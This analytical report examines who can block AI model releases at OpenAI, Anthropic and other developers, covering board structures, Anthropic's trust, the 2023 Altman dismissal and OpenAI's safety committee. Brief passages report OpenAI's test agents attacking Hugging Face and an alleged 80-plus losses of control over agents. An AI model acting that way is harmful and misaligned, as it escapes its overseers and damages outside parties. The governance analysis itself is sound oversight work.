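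One of the two commitments not yet due was to publish a report, at least once a year, on the PBC's progress towards its mission. The first report was due by about the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it by early September. The commitment does not appear to require the report to cover the SSC's decisions, so OpenAI could report only on grants and medical research and still claim to have met it.

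OpenAI reportedly plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner, which could disturb the arrangement further. The Foundation would have to approve any new shares that carry votes on directors, so it could protect its own powers, but the people deciding would mostly be the same directors who wanted the listing. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that these powers and the SSC's contract would survive a listing.

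### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The share structure that the prospectus described as a plan is therefore in force.

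Anthropic tells investors on the front page of its prospectus that it has "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". It has five classes of shares, and only Class A and Class N give their holders a claim on the company's value.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
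| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

Business partners without votes can't elect a friendly director, but a cloud supplier among them still has commercial leverage. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic owes $69.8 billion on purchases and leases within 12 months, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of shares privately alongside the offering.

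### The trust and the four directors it elects

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has seats for five trustees. In its 2023 explanation of the trust, Anthropic argued that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) does not by itself make a company's directors answer to the public. It therefore created the trust as "a different kind of stockholder" that earns nothing when the share price rises and can dismiss a director who neglects the public.

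Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and long-range questions, not daily business. One such question was whether leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully instead of racing to release them first. The trust's power grew in stages, and it now elects four of the seven directors. Its stated purpose is to ensure that Anthropic keeps to the usual PBC balance, so the directors it elects, unlike OpenAI's, may consider financial interests when making safety decisions.

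Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Under the 2023 terms, trustees serve for one year and elect their own successors, so shareholders have no say in the choice. The short term gives the other trustees a yearly chance to drop someone they find difficult. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

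When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The current trustees know a good deal about large institutions and governments, but unlike the former trustee Paul Christiano, none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees without a background in safety research can still ask whether the company followed its own procedures, but they would need expert help to judge whether a reassuring test result was reliable.

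Vacancies can weaken the trust even if its legal powers don't change. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outside analysis of the company's earlier charter, criticized the trustees for not replacing two members who had left and not filling an empty board seat. The trust now has four trustees, so they could split two-two, which would presumably leave the existing directors in place.

### The founders' half of the vote

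The trust chooses four of the directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the Class F share carries more votes than all the other shareholders have combined, so the co-founders decide who fills those seats and public investors have no deciding vote on any of them.

The co-founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. Each founder who remains a member has one vote on how to use it, and a majority decides, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven can therefore direct more than half of the shareholder vote. That number falls as founders leave, and with three members left, two would be enough. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares, so ordinary investors decide. The Class F share lapses once there have been fewer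 than three founders remaining for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

This arrangement protects the founders from investors who dislike a safety decision, but the founders still have a financial interest in such decisions. Each owns about 243 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Together they own about an eighth of the company by value at that price and have a majority of the general vote. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The trustees were meant to have no financial stake.

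Anthropic's founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Their unity could help them keep a safety promise when investors object. It could also leave an employee who disagrees with them few allies among the people with votes.

Once Anthropic's Class F share lapses, the company's board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once widely used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a bidder has to win elections in more than one year to replace most of the directors. The same delay could protect directors whether they keep a costly promise or abandon it.

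### How the trust would stop a release

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive decided to release a model and the trustees thought the release would breach the company's safety policy. The trustees could not order a halt. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the powers in the prospectus do not let them dismiss the chief executive either. They would have to go to the four directors they elect, who form a majority of the seven-member board. Those directors could stop the release or dismiss the chief executive if all of them agreed. If one sided with management, the vote would fail by four to three. The trustees could then remove that director, elect someone else and try again.

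Each step takes time, and each replacement director would need to learn the facts before voting, while a release can happen in an afternoon. The trust's power is therefore better suited to replacing leaders who keep breaking promises than to stopping a particular release. The threat of removal may still influence directors, but only if they believe the trustees would carry it out.

The trustees also need to know about a release before it happens. In 2023, Anthropic gave the Class T shareholder a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. That wording fits a merger better than a new model. The board consults the trustees before it amends the scaling policy, but they learn of release decisions afterwards, so they may find out too late that a release has broken a commitment.

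The board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan may bring useful experience from an industry where regulators can refuse a product. But management makes most release decisions, so a committee that objected would normally need the full board to back it.

Anthropic also uses an exemption that gives management more influence over the board. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Nominating committees usually find and recommend new directors, and Anthropic's includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. The trust can ignore a recommendation for its own four seats, but trustees with little staff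 may come to depend on the names the company suggests.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and built in ways to change it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped to design the trust, describes three. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to rise as the technology grew more powerful. The article calls this last route "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees.

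A failsafe makes sense for an untested body that might use its power badly. But it also lets the people the trust supervises remove it if enough of them agree. How large the supermajority must be and who can vote therefore matter more than the trust's stated purpose.

The listing has changed who those voters are. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. A new share class that gives employees votes on "certain limited matters" is consistent with his reading but does not confirm it, because those words could describe other subjects. If he is right, abolishing the trust would require both the founders and the employees to agree, and outside investors could not force them to.

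Those two groups are less independent of each other than a requirement for both to agree would suggest. The founders manage the company that employs the staff, and both own shares that lose value if the trust blocks a profitable release. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day of trading, so a fall in the share price now affects money they can get by selling. But many joined because of the company's mission and might refuse to vote against a body created to protect it. Staff could therefore decide a dispute between the founders and the trustees, a formal role that OpenAI's employees did not have when they forced their board to take Altman back.

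According to KSL, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the terms about public benefit if the trust lost its share, and the company's filing provides for the possibility that someone who does not share its mission might acquire the company. Without the trust, though, nobody would be in a strong position to insist that the directors put safety first.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have no comparable body above the board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Before it took its present form, DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google did not grant it. DeepMind's leaders and safety committees can advise against a release, but Alphabet's management can overrule them, and Alphabet's board answers to shareholders as corporate boards ordinarily do.

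Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of the votes, so other shareholders cannot replace the directors without him. Meta spent years resisting shareholder activists who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, The Straits Times reports. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle such concerns. The settlement concerned social media, not AI models, but the case shows that a founder with voting control can resist shareholders for years, and that outside legal claims can succeed even after shareholder votes have failed.

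xAI belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes, and SpaceX's own listing in June concentrated power in Musk, its chief executive. xAI was once a public benefit corporation and later dropped that status. A company's owners can usually vote to remove a public purpose from its charter, so PBC status offers little protection when one person controls the vote. At OpenAI, the Foundation would have to approve a change of mission and give notice to the attorneys general first.

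All five developers and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had committees concerned with safety. A director at any of the five developers could cite the accord when arguing with management but could not ask a court to enforce it.

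### Who can block, remove and rewrite

The table lists the powers that the documents and ordinary corporate control provide. It lists a person as able to block a release only if management would have to obey them.

| Developer | Who can block a release | Who can remove the blocker | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The SSC, by requiring a halt. The PBC's board, by majority vote | The Foundation's board, which appoints the PBC's directors and would normally choose the SSC's members | The PBC, with the Foundation's written approval and notice to the attorneys general, for its mission and the Foundation's share rights. The terms for changing the SSC's contract are unpublished |
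| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board, with four of seven votes. The trust only through its directors | The trust, for four directors. The founders' share, for three. The board, for the chief executive | The board, after consulting the trustees, for the scaling policy. The founders and employees together, for the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's board, for managers. Its shareholders, for directors | Alphabet's management and board |
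| Meta | Zuckerberg and the board | Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | Meta's management and board |
| xAI | Musk and SpaceX's board | Musk, through his control of SpaceX | SpaceX's management and board |

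## Case reports: what boards have done

Directors at AI developers rarely use their powers publicly, and the two best-documented cases are both from OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Since 2024 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has delayed at least two models, and its chair says it met no resistance.

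### What the directors knew in 2023

In autumn 2023 the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Dismissing the chief executive took four votes, so the three outsiders needed an insider's vote.

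The outsiders sometimes learned of important decisions late. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that this showed how fast companies make decisions under competitive pressure (SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*). On her account, commercial pressure leaves directors less informed as well as less willing to act. But OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected it to become so popular. Managers may not have told the board because they thought the launch was minor.

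Toner's other complaints are harder to explain as oversights. She accused Altman of lying to the board several times, including about safety precautions and his own financial interests, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal*. In a video deposition that jurors watched in 2026 during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model and that a "culture of lying" had spread from him to other leaders.

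At the same trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits hired by Musk's side, said that a board could not accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reports. Schizer assumed that Molo's account was true, so his opinion is not evidence for it.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for more powerful AI, described another lapse. A version of GPT-4 went into use in India before the company's internal Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed to get into the habit of following its procedures before its models became more dangerous.

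The directors got their best information from executives who chose to come to them. In a podcast summarised by Gizmodo, Toner said that two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman and did not believe he would change, and showed it screenshots of what they considered lying and manipulation. Sutskever separately assembled seventy pages of internal messages to argue that Altman and Brockman should not run the company. He feared Altman enough to send them as disappearing messages, according to Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, which discusses an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. A board with its own staff or an internal audit unit could have gathered such evidence earlier, without waiting for an executive to volunteer it.

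Altman and Toner had also quarrelled personally over a paper she co-wrote, which criticised the excitement around ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for delaying its own chatbot. The Decoder reports allegations that he then tried to get her removed by meeting directors one at a time and playing their statements off against one another. Toner said that he lied to other directors in the process (Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). If so, the other directors had seen for themselves how he treated the board. But Toner also had a personal reason to want him gone, and her account is the most detailed that any of the four has given.

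### Five days in November

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as board chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They had not warned the staff, and they told Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company, only just before the announcement. Toner later explained that Altman would have organised opposition if he had known of their plan, The Decoder reports.

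Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco and spent more than twelve hours a day on the phone, according to Zvi. On one tense call, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him saying that he could not change his personality. Altman does not recall saying this but does not deny it.

On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board brought both men back and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. They also accused the directors of telling managers that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever, whose vote had made the dismissal possible, also signed.

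The employees had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer made it easier to carry out their threat to leave, since those who left would have had a new employer, their old colleagues and plenty of computing power. Signing was also much easier than resigning. About nine in ten employees signed, but nobody knows how many would have left.

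The employees' motives varied. Campbell testified that she had understood that Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. An employee who cared about safety could reasonably have thought the same, especially if the alternative was most of the staff continuing the same work inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit's safety commitments would not have bound them.

Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined the board. Altman did not regain his board seat at that point.

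### What the later inquiries settled

As part of the settlement, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the investigation, but not a full report. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to dismiss him. According to the summary, the directors dismissed him because of a breakdown of trust, not over product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary appeared.

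The summary also criticised the directors for dismissing Altman quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond, and for not foreseeing how badly the dismissal would destabilise the company. The directors who received these findings owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, which is a reason for caution about what they chose to publish.

The finding that safety was not the cause can be reconciled with Toner and McCauley's account, although the two seem to conflict. No director has claimed that the board dismissed Altman to stop a particular dangerous model. Toner told SRF that the board was not getting the information it needed to make sure the company did the right thing, and that it could not do its job without trusting the chief executive. On that account, the directors were trying to restore their ability to oversee OpenAI, including on safety. The case therefore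 provides little evidence about whether a board could block a release.

At the 2026 trial, former directors testified that they had raised concerns about safety procedures, Courthouse News reports. Altman defended himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Under cross-examination, he acknowledged having heard people call him deceptive and a liar (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

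The jury in *Musk v. Altman* was not asked whether OpenAI's directors had good reason to dismiss Altman in 2023, so the verdict does not settle that question. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose, and Altman replied that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that she had told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

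### Too little power, or power used badly

People who think the board lacked power note that it did everything the law allowed and still lost. The directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not stop Microsoft from hiring him or make the staff stay. A better statement would not have made Microsoft withdraw its offer or reduced the value of the employees' shares.

The opposing view is that the directors had enough power and wasted it. They asked several hundred people to accept the removal of a popular leader just before a large share sale, without saying what he had done. Three weeks later, Toner still gave no specific reason in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, saying only that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and its mission. A writer in *Turmoil at OpenAI* (2023) answered that if dishonesty were grounds for dismissal, every chief executive of a large American company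 would lose their job. Robison (2023) notes that Toner had by then acquired an unflattering reputation online. She gave a detailed account only in May 2024, six months too late to influence anyone's decision to sign the letter.

Toner said the board acted suddenly because Altman would have fought back. That explains the secrecy before the dismissal but not the silence afterwards, when he was already fighting back. The directors may have wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them, or they may have feared a lawsuit. Both are serious concerns, but a board can prepare for them by agreeing in advance with its witnesses and lawyers on what it can publish.

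Commentators have also argued about whether the dismissal was justified. Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, defends the directors for challenging Altman's honesty and quotes the journalist Kara Swisher, who thought they were clods with no legitimate reason to doubt him. The evidence that has emerged since, especially Sutskever's file and McCauley's testimony, makes it hard to maintain that the directors had no grounds, but it does not make their handling of the dismissal any better.

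The board's mistakes and its weak position probably made each other worse. A board with little leverage needs an unusually strong public case, and these directors offered almost none. Campbell's testimony suggests that some signatories were more worried about the company's survival than devoted to Altman, so evidence and a credible successor might have won some of them over. People who expected to lose a fortune would have been much less likely to be persuaded.

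### The Safety and Security Committee

The new board created the SSC in May 2024. Taylor chaired it, and the other members were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman, who as chief executive was helping to write advice on the safety of his own management. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent of management and said that it could delay a release until the company addressed the committee's safety concerns. Altman and Taylor left the committee. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, served alongside D'Angelo and Seligman. The restructuring of October 2025 made the SSC a committee of the OpenAI Foundation.

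Kolter described the committee's record under oath on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, where he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed the model. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

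This is the best evidence that an overseer inside a leading developer has made it delay a release. Kolter testified under oath, which makes his account more reliable than a company blog post, though as chair he had an interest in showing that the committee worked. The requests for data may matter more than the formal delays. If the company cannot release a model before the committee's final review, a director can delay the release by asking a question, and managers can comply without having to admit they lost an argument.

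Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. A three-month delay that let a rival take OpenAI's customers would test the committee's power much more than a three-day delay to let engineers finish an evaluation. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the two delays were too short to be worth fighting over. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the committee found a danger that the company's own safety staff had missed or endorsed a delay that those staff already wanted.

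It is also hard to say whether two formal delays is a lot, because that depends on how many releases the committee reviewed. About 600 days passed between the committee becoming independent and Kolter's testimony. If OpenAI released major models at the industry rate that Gomez and colleagues cite, about one every 110 days, the committee would have reviewed five or six, and two delays would be a large share. But OpenAI also released many smaller models and updates, and if the committee reviewed all of those too, it formally delayed only a small fraction of the releases it reviewed.

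OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to Not For Private Gain, but it has not said whether the committee knew about the failures that preceded the attack. California sued both the company and the Foundation in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. It also said that it has published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). If the number in the complaint is right, the number of those incidents that reached the committee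 would be better evidence of its oversight than the number of models it has delayed.

### What the critics say about its independence

OpenAI claims that its restructuring preserved "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" (OpenAI). The critics at Not For Private Gain are much less favourable in their September 2026 review. They welcome the two delays but doubt that a handful of part-time directors can supervise a company of OpenAI's size without their own staff.

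Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on areas such as curing diseases and the economic effects of AI (OpenAI Foundation). That fits Taylor's description of the Foundation in court as a grant-maker.

About 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to Lopatto and Field, who covered Kolter's testimony. These employees work for the company that the committee supervises, and their managers can decide what goes into a briefing and how alarming it sounds. Kolter can judge the technical evidence he is shown himself, but a committee without its own analysts would have trouble noticing what was missing.

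The critics are also concerned about the directors' outside business interests. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten people on the Foundation's board in early September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

| Director | Tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
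| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |

These ties create different incentives. A bank that depends on OpenAI's models may want new ones quickly, but also needs them to be reliable. A director who owns part of a supplier has a simpler interest, because the supplier earns more when OpenAI trains and sells more. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, says that about two months after the restructuring OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares. It also puts Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

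The site calls this a pattern of self-dealing, which the holdings alone do not prove. A stake in a supplier gives a director a reason to favour growth, but it does not show that he voted for it or that the contract was bad for OpenAI. D'Angelo's position matters most for safety, since he was on the SSC when it became independent. A committee member who would lose money from a long pause should at least tell the other members so, and perhaps leave the decision to them. OpenAI has not published its conflict of interest policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires either.

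### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center (OpenAI Foundation). He has also worked on AI safety for the US government and served as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Few directors at any developer are better able to question a safety assessment on technical grounds.

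In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years, and warned that these figures were subjective. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he said that his decision neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices. He was encouraged that the other committee members, the board and management took these issues seriously.

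Christiano has no seat on the company's board, so his appointment met OpenAI's obligation to add a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack and notes that nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards. But one well-informed member has more influence on a small committee than on the full board. His first test would be whether he can persuade the other members to delay a model the company wants to release.

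His candour has already had consequences outside the boardroom. In its complaint, the state quotes a warning about catastrophic loss of control that matches a passage of Christiano's statement word for word, and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. When a director says publicly how dangerous he thinks the technology is, the company has a harder time claiming later that nobody warned it, so OpenAI's lawyers might prefer future directors to say less.

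Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The SSC does not yet meet that standard. Outsiders learned that it had delayed two models from Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI has still not published the details.

### The missing mission report

OpenAI's first annual report on progress towards its mission, due by about the end of October 2026, could have supplied them. News coverage up to 1 December does not seem to mention the report, though OpenAI may have published it without attracting attention. Not For Private Gain had asked the company to say in the report when and how the SSC had used its powers, how it had learned of safety incidents, and how much money and staff it had received.

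OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). A director can still argue that an unsafe model would not benefit humanity, but can no longer cite the word "safely" in support.

### Why the delays held and the dismissal did not

The committee's delays had several advantages over the dismissal of Altman. A delayed model still goes on sale, so employees keep nearly all the value of their shares and have little reason to leave. Managers keep their jobs and can present the wait as ordinary caution. A request for more test data is also easy to explain, whereas the directors in 2023 were asking people to trust their judgment of Altman's character. In terms of the bargaining example, a short delay puts so little of the company's value at risk that even a weak board can insist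 on it.

That comparison is limited because the people on the committee joined or stayed after Altman had won, and they knew what had happened to their predecessors. They may have requested only delays that they expected management to accept, so two successful requests are consistent with either a powerful committee or one that was careful about what it requested. The formal powers, OpenAI's size and public attention to AI also changed between 2023 and 2026, so nobody can attribute the different results to any one of these causes.

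The dismissal shows that a board with full legal authority can lose control of a company within days if the staff can leave together and a rich partner will hire them. Kolter's testimony shows that a committee can delay a model at least twice and keep its position. In neither case did an overseer block a release at great cost to the company, which is the situation safety commitments exist for. Both cases also come from one company under the same chief executive, whose relationship with the board may have mattered more than the board's structure.

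### Anthropic's trustees and directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has elected directors, as its terms allow, but there is no public account of it removing one, or of the board halting a model that management wanted to release. The board's best-documented decision on a safety commitment was to loosen one, by dropping the promise to pause in the February 2026 policy. Anthropic has not published what the trustees advised.

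Anthropic's directors and trustees may have agreed with management each time, or settled their disagreements in private. The company's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its board may have had fewer reasons to confront them than OpenAI's board had to confront Altman.

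## Case reports: what internal safety teams have been able to stop

A model can do harm long before the board votes on its release. Engineers and safety staff decide from week to week whether to continue a test, restart a training run or let colleagues use a new model. In June 2026, OpenAI employees traced suspicious activity to a test and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused training, halted tests and held back a model shortly before its planned release, mostly after something had gone wrong.

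### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's life. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in closed environments. OpenAI's employees then use it for practical work, and finally customers get it. The model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

At OpenAI, safety staff run the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees, assesses the results. Not For Private Gain reports that, under the company's Preparedness Framework, the group determines which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision, which the Safety and Security Committee can override by ordering a halt. A safety engineer's warning may have to get past both the advisory group and management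 before it reaches anyone who can overrule the chief executive.

The advisory group's role has little legal protection. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it violates this framework, but Not For Private Gain found that the framework leaves out the advisory group's responsibilities and mostly covers models that the company releases to outsiders. In its latest description of the process, OpenAI says that staff's conclusions about a model "may be reviewed" with the group, but doesn't say when a manager must consult it.

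Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the officer and the chief executive approve releases together. Anthropic's anonymous complaints procedure covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so an employee who thinks a permitted release is unwise has to persuade the officer and the chief executive not to approve it.

A review before release also comes too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI was still testing, so no release review could have stopped them. On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. Ideally these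 documents would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, like those that aviation and nuclear engineers write. OpenAI called that standard aspirational. By 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases. However, a document that the company writes and approves itself restrains it only if somebody is free to reject the argument.

### The promise of computing power

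In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments, and the company said it would give this work, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had not delivered that share.

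The wording made the promise smaller than it sounded and hard to enforce. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team would be due 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if the company spread them evenly. If OpenAI was using 400 units a year by 2026, the team's 5 would be just over 1 per cent of that. The company could also have said at any point before July 2027 that most of the 20 units would come later. Leike could complain that his team was short of computing power, but he could not easily have proved a breach.

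OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year into the four years over which it had promised to spend a share of its computing power on alignment. After that, no team had an obvious claim to the rest of that share.

Three years after the pledge, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called dividing up computing power the company's hardest problem. According to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), he said that "Mark or Jakub" make the actual decisions about research, apparently meaning Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. A safety team therefore has to ask for computing power from executives who, however much they may care about safety, also need it to train the next, more capable model.

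### Teams closed and leaders lost

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time before they reached a breaking point. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that OpenAI folded the remaining members of their team into its wider research.

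OpenAI kept some of the researchers when it closed their team. Spreading them around the company could help, since a safety researcher who works beside the people training a model may see problems earlier than one in a separate department. But the researchers lost two senior leaders who could argue for computing power for the whole group. A researcher who now reports to the head of a capability project also has to raise concerns with the person whose work those concerns might delay.

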